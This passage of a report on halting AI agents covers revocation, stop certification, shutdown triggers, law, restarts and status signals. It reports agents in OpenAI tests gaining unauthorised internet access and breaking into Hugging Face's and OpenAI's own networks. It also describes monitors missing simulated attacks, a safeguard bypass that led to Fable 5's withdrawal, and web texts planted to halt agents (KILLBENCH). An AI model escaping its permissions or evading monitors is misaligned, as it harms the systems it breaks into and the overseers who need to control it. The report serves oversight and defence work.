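When the revocation reached the gateways, they denied every later call, although the agent was free to retry or try another tool. Comparing 31 calls with 344 would be misleading, because an agent soon gives up when its calls are refused but has reason to continue when they succeed. The agent also performed poorly, passing the benchmark's check on only 4 of 60 attempts across all conditions. A better model might make fewer calls and do more with each, but a gateway that still holds the old permission would allow those calls too.

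#### Checking for completion

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects evidence from all six stages. Someone must first list the gateways, which calls to watch and how long to watch. The monitor then reports one of four results: complete within those bounds, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. A late receipt can't erase a violation.

The researchers compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was complete. Software that treated a stored message as completion wrongly passed the other seven. Software that required a receipt from every gateway wrongly passed five, because it ignored missing evidence and actions that had already gone through. The monitor wrongly passed none. The researchers wrote the cases, so this is more a check of the logic than an independent trial.

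Keycloak had marked receiver B's message as delivered, so it had nothing left to send. A missing gateway receipt has to trigger another attempt instead. In a simulation that blocked half of the direct deliveries, direct messages backed up by a repair channel left fewer than two stale calls per gateway, compared with about 50 for gateways that regularly read a shared log. But a second delivery route adds traffic, and the repair design exceeded the message limit that the researchers had set beforehand.

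Alternatively, each gateway can fetch the current state itself and refuse all requests once its copy is too old, like the Mandato gateway described earlier. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tests a checkpoint that fetches updates every five seconds and keeps each response for five seconds. The longest delay between revocation and complete refusal was 5.2 seconds, and the average was 2.6. When disconnected from the revocation service, the checkpoint refused all requests once its stored response had expired. Receiver B's gateways would have closed within seconds under a rule like this, but it would also have caused some false stops, as such rules usually do.

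### Work that a service has already accepted

A gateway can admit the $300 purchase a moment before a revocation and then enforce the revocation perfectly. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what happens to work that was already admitted inside software that many companies use.

Kubernetes runs programs across groups of machines. Santos-Grueiro paused a request after Kubernetes had approved it, deleted the permission it relied on and confirmed that a new request failed. When the old request resumed, Kubernetes carried it out in all 30 trials.

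Kafka passes messages between programs. A Kafka server that had not yet applied a revocation accepted a forbidden message in all ten trials. Even after every server had applied the revocation, a request approved earlier could still write its message.

Santos-Grueiro found a similar result with NATS, another messaging system, after deleting the contents of a queue. NATS reported no messages stored or pending, but in all 30 trials an application had already collected a message and went on to publish its result. An operator who empties an agent's job queue and sees zeros could easily conclude that the work is over while a job is still running.

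None of the three systems violated its documented guarantees. The tests held each request at the worst moment, so they show what can happen but not how often. The dangerous interval may last a fraction of a second for an ordinary web request, but an agent's jobs can wait in a queue for hours, which makes the problem more serious for agents.

The repairs differ in whether they can stop a purchase already in progress. In Kubernetes, a second permission check shortly before saving stopped all 30 old requests. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro labelled each request with the version of the authority that had approved it. A revocation closes that version to new requests, waits for those already in progress to finish, and only then reports success. The operator can rely on that report, but a purchase in progress still goes through. The full Kafka repair let unrelated work continue and reduced message throughput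 by 15% to 19% in the test system.

### Certifying a stop across several services

An operator with a dozen services needs to combine their separate reports into one answer. The operator has to establish what Zhu and Wang call "root-scoped quiescence". The root is an original grant of authority, such as the company's permission for the purchasing agent to spend. It is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new action at any of the listed services.

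Their main counterexample involves a message in a queue. Applied to the $300 task, it runs as follows:

1. Before 14:00, the purchasing agent puts a job for the sub-agent in a durable queue, and a supplier reserves $300 of goods.
2. At 14:00 the operator's controller asks for the task to be cancelled and gets a reply reporting success.
3. The controller revokes the purchasing agent's token.
4. The controller confirms that the purchasing agent's process has exited.
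5. At 14:06 the sub-agent takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a purchase.

The controller's observations in steps 2 to 4 were all correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the work had stopped. The authority had already moved into a message and a reservation, neither of which the controller had checked.

The coordinator that Zhu and Wang propose as a remedy, introduced earlier as a way to run an orderly pause, works in four steps.

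The issuer that granted the authority should be the one to revoke it. The operation that revokes the grant also saves a fixed list of the services involved and of every message already sent under it.

**Each service installs its own barrier.** The barrier is the fence described earlier, and it takes effect at a definite point in the service's log. Services install their barriers at different times, so some actions will get through after the revocation is issued. If the wallet provider accepts a payment at 14:00:10 and installs its barrier at 14:00:20, the payment stands, but the provider has to issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the barrier. Both events are in the provider's log, so nobody has to compare two companies' clocks to establish their order.

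Every message in transit has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded outcome: a named job accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

**The agent's reported status should be "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".** If any item is known to be live, the status is "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. If no item is known to be live but some evidence is absent or contradictory, the status is "unknown". The agent's own statement that it has finished does not change either status to "stopped".

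"Stopped" has a narrow meaning here. The agent's process may still be running, and a purchase made before the barrier remains a purchase.

#### Tests and assumptions

In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, an already scheduled action failed only when the controller had both withdrawn the authority and put up a barrier. Each time, the worker acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action, so the difference came from the barrier rather than the timing.

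The barrier also held after a restart and against a second process that had loaded its records before the cut. The two cases with missing evidence produced "unknown". A separately written checker agreed with the results in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and then made to look internally consistent. Every case came out as intended, which is reassuring about the program but provides little evidence about real payment companies or suppliers.

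The researchers also prove that the coordinator never answers "stopped" wrongly, on nine assumptions. The ones most likely to fail in practice are that:

- the frozen list includes every service and message route that the authority can reach;
- each service applies its barrier at the point where it commits to an action;
- every job carries a record of the grant that authorised it;
- nobody can forge or lose the records.

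If even one route is forgotten, the first of these assumptions fails and the proof no longer applies. The coordinator can finish only if two further assumptions hold, roughly that every service eventually responds and every message eventually reaches an ending. If one service never recovers, the answer stays at "unknown" or "not stopped".

### A sub-agent with two sources of authority

The simplest way to stop sub-agents is to disable everything below the stopped agent. This is safe when each sub-agent has one parent, but a company may have several agents share a sub-agent. Suppose the sub-agent with the $300 task also works for the company's travel agent, and has started a helper that converts currencies. Disabling everything below the purchasing agent would stop the sub-agent and its helper, and the travel bookings would fail even though nobody had questioned them.

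Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. An agent is authorised if it can be reached from an original source of authority by following valid arrows. When someone withdraws a delegation, the agents that should stop are:

agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

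In the example, the operator withdraws the arrow from the purchasing agent to the sub-agent. The sub-agent and its helper are still reachable through the travel agent, so neither should stop. If the travel agent had never used the sub-agent, both should stop.

A rule based only on one company's records has the opposite problem. If the currency helper ran at another firm and depended entirely on the purchasing agent, a shutdown limited to the first company's systems would not reach it.

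Withdrawing several delegations together can also go wrong. Suppose the operator stops both the purchasing agent and the travel agent. If the software assesses each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the sub-agent still has the other parent, so it leaves the sub-agent running with no authority. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. The correct method is to remove all the withdrawn delegations first and then check which agents are still reachable. This matters in an emergency, when an operator is likely to stop several agents at once.

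The VERA tests replayed 500 runs of workflows built in LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had another valid source of authority. VERA left the shared agent active in all 320, while disabling everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. These results follow directly from the two rules. Each workflow ran 20 times, so the 320 withdrawals are probably repeats of 16 distinct ones. In another 880 withdrawals, some of the agents that should have lost authority were in a different organisation's domain, and a shutdown limited to one domain always missed some of them.

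The workflows were the researchers' own, so they don't show how common sharing is. In their survey of 28 applications by other developers, 31 of the 47 workflow diagrams extracted from the code had at least one step with more than one parent. This is only a hint, because the diagrams show which step can follow which, not who granted authority to whom.

#### What a surviving sub-agent may finish

Even if the sub-agent keeps running, the travel agent's permission to use it should not let the $300 task continue, because that task began under the purchasing agent's authority. Zhu and Wang handle this by recording which grant each task relies on. To continue after its grant is revoked, a task needs a fresh authorisation under another valid grant, for the same remaining work and with no wider effects. Without one, the $300 task ends and the travel bookings go on.

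Their scheme also covers authority that needs two approvals. If finance and purchasing must both authorise a payment, withdrawing either approval should block it. VERA's rule treats each source of authority as sufficient on its own, so it would still allow the payment after one approval was withdrawn.

Leaving a shared sub-agent running makes sense when the operator distrusts the purchasing agent's instructions but not the sub-agent. If an attacker may have reached the sub-agent too, the attacker could also exploit the authority it holds from its second source. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key. An operator who doesn't yet know whether the sub-agent is compromised has reason to disable it first and restore its travel work after checking it, even though some bookings will fail.

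### Services with no barrier, query or expiry

All these methods depend on what outside services can enforce or report. Suppose the sub-agent submitted the $300 order through a service that can't block actions under a withdrawn authority, can't report what it still has outstanding, and sets no time after which a pending job lapses. Zhu and Wang show that nobody can certify such a service as stopped. It may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed job that will place the order at 17:00, and the two cases look the same from outside. Any method that returns "stopped" in the first case will also return it, wrongly, in the second, so the only safe answer is "unknown".

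The six-stage monitor has the same limit. It can't certify a gateway that returns no receipt or one missing from the list, and no message can force a disconnected gateway to update. VERA determines which agents should lose their authority, based on the delegations and withdrawals that the checking party has received. It leaves delivery to other software, so its result doesn't show that a service has acted on the withdrawal.

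Sometimes a service has the missing control, but the agent's tool leaves it out. For each of 20 operations, Santos-Grueiro checked whether one control in the service's own interface carried over to the tool that an agent would use. The tool preserved the control in 11 operations, omitted or weakened it in four, and moved it to a different point in the process in five. GitHub, for example, can refuse to merge code that has changed since somebody approved it, but the agent's tool had no way to request that check. An operator may therefore be able to certify a service by connecting to it directly.

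If a service offers only an expiry, the operator can wait for it, provided that the expiry applies to jobs the service has already accepted as well as to the credential.

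## Who or what should trigger the stop, and who may restart the agent

Even a stop that can reach every service works only if a person or an automated system triggers it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by AI agents taking a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff traced the activity to the agents but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, agents in the company's tests broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

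Because of episodes like this, some people want software that stops an agent without human approval. Others want a person to decide, because false alarms would lead to needless stops, which also do harm.

### What can set off a stop automatically

Three kinds of trigger are common:

- A **spending-rate limit** trips when the agent pays out more than a set amount in a set time. It catches a runaway loop quickly, but misses an agent that buys the wrong things slowly, and a legitimate bulk order can trip it.
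- A **failure counter** trips after, say, five failed calls in a row. It ends pointless retries, but an outage at one payment provider can stop every agent that uses it.
- An **anomaly alert** compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, or has a second model review its reasoning and actions. It can notice a strange payee at an ordinary price, which the other two can't.

The first two are simple rules that an operator can test in an afternoon. Anomaly alerts are less predictable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary faults may be easier to catch, but the absence of an alert doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

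OpenAI offers its customers a monitor that can automatically stop an agent's conversation. *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The monitor also reviews actions without delaying them, so a quick payment may go out before the review is finished.

People are unreliable in a different way, because they may not press a stop button when it is needed. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

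### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed its rules so that its monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model's actions look misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

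The rule requires whoever wants to continue to justify doing so. In June, the staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt alone would have been enough reason to pause it.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. By late October it had put four automated layers ahead of the human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

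Half an hour is reasonable for an intrusion that unfolds over days, but long for payments. An agent wasting $50 a minute would lose $1,500 in that time, and Knight Capital would have lost about $300 million.

Whether a monitor should stop the agent automatically or wait for a person to decide depends on how many of its alarms are real. Suppose the purchasing agent goes wrong on one day in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 1% of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in twelve is real. If waiting for a person costs $1,500 when the alarm is real, it costs about $124 per alarm on average. Stopping at once avoids that loss but causes about eleven needless stops for every useful one. With these figures, automatic stopping is cheaper as long as a false stop costs less than about $135. Delaying an order for printer paper costs far less than that, but losing a hotel room may cost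 more.

The operator can limit the harm from a false stop by letting software take only steps that are easy to undo. When a trigger trips, the gateway immediately blocks new payments, and a person then has 30 minutes to either lift the block or also revoke credentials and cancel orders. Products differ in how much of this they automate. Okta's switch, for example, still needs an administrator to trigger it.

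### An automatic pause at Balancer

Decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain hold and exchange money, has tried automatic pauses with real money at stake. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a protocol for exchanging tokens, and took more than $100 million from its pools. According to Balancer, an automated monitoring service paused the newest pools of the affected type, which protected the money in them.

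Administrators could no longer pause many of the pools that had been running for years. Balancer had given each pool a limited period in which administrators could pause it, so that nobody would have permanent power to freeze users' money, and for these pools that period had ended. A faster alarm would not have helped them. Pausing a pool also could not bring back tokens that had already left it.

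An agent's operator could make the same mistake by automating the alarm but letting the login needed to carry out the stop expire. A rehearsal should therefore test the whole sequence, from the trigger to the refused payment.

### What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez provides the broadest evidence on who stops AI systems, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately apply the rules to the other 1,400.

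The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each remaining incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a procedure set in advance and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm.

In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count. The 241 stops came from:

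- a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76);
- a government agency or other executive body (58);
- a court (41);
- a platform or cloud provider that cut the system off (34);
- a technical cut-off built into the system (32).

The built-in cut-off, a kill switch in the strict sense, was the rarest of the five.

Perez also asked why the other systems kept running. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. Automatic triggers are meant for such failures. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to require it or the technology to do it had not yet been built.

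| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was the missing piece in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Of those 30 systems, 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. Only six were software agents, which is too few to support a conclusion about agents that buy things. Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simple tools.

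The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail. A stop that works in the first minute rarely makes the news, so it rarely enters the database. The mix of incidents also reflects what journalists and the public notice, such as deepfakes.

The coding has weaknesses too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either, since Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the coding of five.

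The number of cases attributed to missing authority rather than missing technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a gap in the law, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible. A reader who gives more weight to the technical obstacle would attribute many of these cases to missing technology instead. The low share of built-in cut-offs among the recorded stops doesn't depend on that rule.

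### Who may order a stop under existing law

Perez also surveyed the forty laws, standards and company policies mentioned earlier. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law on AI. Only three of these provide for stopping a running system, and none fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

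Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this power would work in an emergency because so many agencies hold it.

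The EU AI Act leaves the decision to stop an AI system mostly to private firms. A firm using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. But the provider writes those instructions, and the firm may have no independent way to discover the risk. Public authorities can restrict or recall a system, but they have no power to press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

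The start date for that duty is also uncertain. The Act originally applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that relies on Article 14 should check which date now applies to it.

No US law specifically lets an official halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create one. Developers above a certain size would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill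 had one cosponsor, went to a subcommittee and had not become law when Perez published the survey in October. Even if it passed, a company running a purchasing agent on a rented model would probably fall below its thresholds.

For that company, the authority to stop the agent has to come from its own rules and contracts. A night-shift employee who sees strange payments needs to know in advance that they may stop the agent without waking a manager.

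### Stops by people outside the operator's control

Sometimes a counterparty or victim is the first to notice a faulty agent. Hugging Face had no access to the agents that attacked it in July 2026 and didn't know who ran them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July. Trend Micro notes that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said the model responsible was "still not known". OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

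Hugging Face could therefore stop the harm to itself without identifying anyone. Speed mattered more than identification, and the company used a Chinese AI model to help. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need wide access to nearly state-of-the-art tools within hours or even minutes of such an attack.

But shutting an agent out of one company does not stop it. From 13 to 19 July, agents in the same tests were breaking into OpenAI's own internal networks. Hugging Face couldn't have warned the operator earlier because it did not know whom to call.

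#### Text that tells an agent to stop

A website could instead try to halt an agent by placing text where the agent will read it. Lee, Kim and Park built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2026). They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's contact details, and put a stopping text on the second page each agent visited. They counted the text as successful if the agent stopped on first reading it, and excluded agents that had already refused the task.

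The best text stopped agents 47% of the time on average, and a plain legal warning did so 23% of the time. One combination of model and agent design stopped in 98% of cases, while the least responsive model averaged about 9% across all the texts. The texts were much less effective when the agent had been told beforehand to ignore such messages.

The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. An agent completed 79% of legitimate tasks when there was no text, 22% with the best text, and under 2% with the legal warning. A shop that put such a text on its checkout page would lose much of its legitimate business from agents.

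Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that reached the second page saw the text, which a real website can't do, so the success rates are upper limits. They ran each combination once and did not measure whether the harm occurred. Developers are also training agents to ignore instructions in web pages, because attackers put instructions there too. If any website can use such a text to stop an agent, a rival can use it to interrupt a legitimate purchase.

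An outsider's better option is to refuse the agent's requests and report the problem to its operator, who can use a proper stop. The operator should check who sent the report, since Perez points out that an attacker could impersonate someone entitled to order a stop. If the report is unverified, the operator can reasonably apply the reversible block on new payments and then take a quick look at the log.

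### Restarting too early

OpenAI had already paused its tests once before the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 5 July 2026, after an outage in an internal service, it opened a security incident. According to OpenAI, the team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had unauthorised internet access again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

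The people leading the response had fixed the problems they knew about. Another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the response leaders hadn't learned how significant this was. They restarted the agents because the service was working again, which was poor evidence that the agents would now stay within their permissions.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under new controls, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company was running smaller tests first to see how the models behaved.

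OpenAI had followed a similar course with a model built for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused access after staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

### The staged return of Fable 5

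The return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a restart can work when a government has ordered the stop. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

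The government based its decision on a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities, but it trained a new filter that blocked the method. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

Anthropic could make the repair, but it couldn't decide alone that the repair was good enough. There was also specific evidence that the new filter stopped the method that had caused the withdrawal. That is a better basis for a restart than a general assurance, although it is little evidence that the safeguards would stop other methods. The process is less useful as a model. The government never published its order or stated the legal basis for it, so nobody outside could tell what would satisfy the government.

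Perez proposes that emergency orders include the reasons for the stop, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. The orders would also expire after a short time unless the authority showed that they were still necessary. Expiry is a useful check on a government that stops somebody else's system, but it would be a mistake for a company stopping its own purchasing agent, because the agent could start spending again before anyone had found the fault.

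### Bringing the purchasing agent back

One person should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should normally take two, at least one of whom doesn't depend on the agent's work, because a bad restart can repeat the original loss, while a needless stop causes some delay. Requiring two approvers slows down an emergency stop at a wallet provider, but the same rule is useful for restarts.

Before the restart they would need to know what caused the fault, and that the agent no longer repeats it when someone replays the same situation. They would also need to have settled the $900 payment and the other open items. The agent could then return in stages:

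| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up prices and draft orders, with no power to pay | A person finds nothing wrong in a day's drafts |
| 2 | Spend up to $500 a day, with a person approving each order | A week of orders matches the suppliers' and payment providers' records |
| 3 | Spend up to $5,000 a day, as before | None, but the automatic triggers stay on |

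These limits and times are examples, and a company with cheap, refundable purchases could move faster. If the log shows that the alarm was false, one person can lift the block on payments and adjust the trigger. If nobody can find the cause, the second stage may have to become permanent, since a week without problems is weak evidence against a fault that occurs once in 1,000 days.

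## The case for telling counterparties that an agent has stopped

When the operator stops the purchasing agent at 14:00, a supplier is holding stock for it until 17:00. At 15:00 the supplier turns away another buyer and loses a sale that would have earned, say, $120. A message from the operator at 14:05 could have prevented that loss. None of the three ways of halting an agent notifies the supplier automatically, so the operator has to decide whether to do so, and how.

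### What counterparties can do with the news

A supplier that knows about the stop can sell the stock instead of waiting, and its software can stop waiting too. Without that knowledge, a supplier's agent that asks for confirmation every 30 seconds will send 360 unanswered messages between 14:00 and 17:00. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, point out that a crashed agent looks like a slow one, so other agents keep calling it. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and in any pair one agent may be waiting for the other without being able to see its state.

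The supplier can also stop relying on the agent. Otherwise, the supplier might book a van for the expected order, or buy more stock because the agent has ordered every week since spring.

Notice also protects the operator. Suppose an attacker has copied the agent's login for the supplier's website, and the operator has forgotten that the login exists. The attacker can order on account without going through the operator's gateway, so only the supplier can refuse the order. Notice extends the stop to systems that the operator doesn't control, which is probably the best argument for it.

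Finally, a notice can direct counterparties' questions to someone who will answer them. The seller of the $1,200 goods, who wants to know at 15:00 whether another colour will do, can ask that person instead of the stopped agent. A notice also lets companies that depend on the agent for a service switch to another provider.

### Why paused, revoked and unreachable need separate values

"Offline" is too vague for the supplier to act on, because it could mean that the agent is paused, revoked or unreachable. A pause is a temporary stop chosen by the operator, and a revocation is a permanent one. "Unreachable" means only that somebody tried to contact the agent and failed, and the operator may not know.

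| Status | Who sets it | What the supplier does with the held stock | New orders in the agent's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | The operator | Follows the operator's instructions, or asks | Refuses them for now |
| Revoked | The operator, or whoever issued the credential | Releases it unless a person confirms the order | Refuses them permanently |
| Unreachable | Whoever tried to contact the agent | Keeps it until the agreed time and contacts the operator | Checks the agent's authority first |

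Merging any two of these values causes mistakes. If a pause looks like a revocation, the supplier may close the account, and the company then has to apply for a new one. If a revocation looks like a pause, the supplier may keep stock for an agent that will never return. Treating an unreachable agent as revoked means good orders get cancelled because of a network fault. Treating it as paused is worse in one respect, because everyone assumes a person is handling a problem that perhaps nobody has noticed.

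The Agent Status Protocol, a draft proposal from October 2026, has separate status values for an agent that an operator has paused, one that is finishing its current work, one that has shut down cleanly and one that is unreachable. Agents send heartbeats to a status server. An agent may not report itself unreachable; the server assigns that value after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message, which is 25 seconds for an agent that reports every ten seconds. The longest interval the draft permits is 300 seconds, so detection can take 12.5 minutes.

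The draft also has a separate set of values for restrictions such as quarantine, and an agent can't clear a restriction that its operator imposed. But if the operator revokes the credential that a quarantined agent uses to report, the server rejects the agent's messages and soon marks it unreachable. An observer who saw only the unreachable status could mistake the operator's deliberate act for a network fault.

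An outside supplier would normally see none of this, because each status server covers one deployment. The operator would have to copy the relevant value into a signal that outsiders can read.

#### A precedent from the early 2000s

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, gave software agents a "suspended" state more than twenty years ago. Gosmar and colleagues recount that its standard described a platform with a directory of agents, each of which could be initiated, active, suspended, waiting or in transit between machines. An agent could suspend itself, but only the platform's management system could resume it. While an agent was suspended, the message service either stored its messages or forwarded them to another address.

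Both rules would suit the purchasing agent. The first would keep a faulty agent from restarting itself, and the second would send the seller's question about the colour to a person. But FIPA's directory covered agents on a single platform, while the purchasing agent and the seller belong to different companies.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. These states separate revoking an agent from deleting it, so the records survive for anyone who later has to establish what the agent did.

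### Five kinds of status signal

#### A reply that the agent is unavailable

The simplest signal is a standard web status code. When the supplier's software sends a request to the agent's address, the operator's server replies with code 503, which means the service is temporarily unavailable. The server can add a "Retry-After" header containing a date or a number of seconds. A value of 7,200 sent at 14:00 means the caller should try again at 16:00.

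The operator has to keep something running at the address to send that reply. Otherwise, the caller gets no answer and can conclude only that the agent is unreachable. The code also doesn't distinguish a pause from routine maintenance or too much traffic. The signal is more useful for agents that provide a service, because an agent that only buys things may have no address for suppliers to call.

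#### A task state

MCP and A2A let a requester look up the state of a task, but neither has a state for "paused". Only a task's client can see its state in A2A, as Gosmar and colleagues note, and that state doesn't show whether the agent itself is working.

Another problem with the held stock is that the supplier is doing the work, so its system sets the task's state and the purchasing agent reads it. The purchasing agent's operator can cancel the task or send a message about it, but can't set its state directly. If the agent were doing a job for another company, its operator could mark that job as waiting for input and explain that a person has to review it.

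#### A signed status list

A status list works rather like the lists of stolen card numbers that shops once kept beside the till. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) have each written a specification for one, called Bitstring Status List and Token Status List. Both work in roughly this way:

1. When the company issues the agent's credential, it writes into it the web address of a list and a position on that list, such as number 48,211.
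2. The company publishes the list as a long string of bits, compressed and signed. A zero at position 48,211 means that the credential is in good standing.
3. At 14:00 the operator changes that entry, and the company signs and publishes the list again.
4. The supplier downloads the list, checks the signature and looks up the position.

In the W3C's specification, each entry normally records either revocation, which is permanent, or suspension, which the issuer can undo. An issuer that wants both needs two entries. The IETF's version can use one, two, four or eight bits for each credential and defines values for valid, invalid and suspended. One bit per credential can't represent "suspended" as well as the other two, so the issuer has to choose a larger size before any emergency. Neither specification has a standard value for "unreachable", which is sensible because the issuer may not know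 whether the agent is answering.

Because the supplier downloads the whole list, the issuer doesn't learn which agent the supplier is checking. The W3C sets a minimum of 131,072 entries for this reason. But anyone who has seen the agent's credential knows its position in the list and can keep checking that entry, so a competitor that once dealt with the agent could find out each time it stopped.

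Parties other than the supplier could also check a list. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that the wallet holding the agent's credentials check the W3C list before it signs anything for a counterparty. This would help suppliers that never check, unless the attacker has copied the key out of the wallet.

#### A pushed security event

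A supplier that relies on a list has to keep checking it. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the supplier receives notifications instead. Companion specifications define the events that these notifications report. For example, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines one for a revoked session.

The supplier first registers with the operator's login service and names the agents it wants to hear about. When the operator ends the agent's session at 14:00, the service creates a short signed message that identifies the session, the type of event and the time. The service can push the message to the supplier's server, or the supplier can collect it by polling. The supplier's server confirms receipt, checks the signature and then has to act on the event. Keycloak's support for this is still experimental. Liu and colleagues used it in the revocation tests described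 earlier, where the old permission could stay in force after a confirmed delivery.

Pushed events can arrive within seconds, but a supplier that receives nothing can't tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. The framework lets the supplier request a test message to find out. CAEP's revoked-session event also has no field for "paused until 16:00". A related specification, RISC, has events for disabling and re-enabling an account, which match a pause more closely. The larger obstacle is that both companies have to set up the connection before the emergency. Two firms that trade every day can reasonably do this, but a shop that the agent found this morning is unlikely to have done so.

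#### A registry entry

A registry is a shared directory of agents. When an agent stops, the operator changes its entry, and anyone considering a deal with the agent can look it up. Unlike a pushed event, a registry can reach strangers, but only if the entry has a field showing whether the agent has stopped and somebody keeps it up to date.

*TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry with the statuses pending, active, verified, expired, suspended and revoked. An agent's owner, a verifier or the registry's governing body can change its status, and a missed renewal or reports from the community can also lead to a change. Letting others change the status is useful when an owner ignores a dangerous agent. It also gives a competitor a reason to file a false report, so a supplier should be able to see who changed it.

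The five signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Who issues it | Who must look | How out of date it can be | Who learns of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable reply | The operator's web server | Whoever calls the agent | Current when sent, then as old as the caller's last request | Anyone who calls |
| Task state | The party doing the task | The party that requested it | As old as the last lookup | The parties to that task |
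| Status list | The issuer of the credential, or a service it appoints | The supplier, before relying on the agent | Up to the permitted age of a saved copy | Anyone who knows the agent's position on the list |
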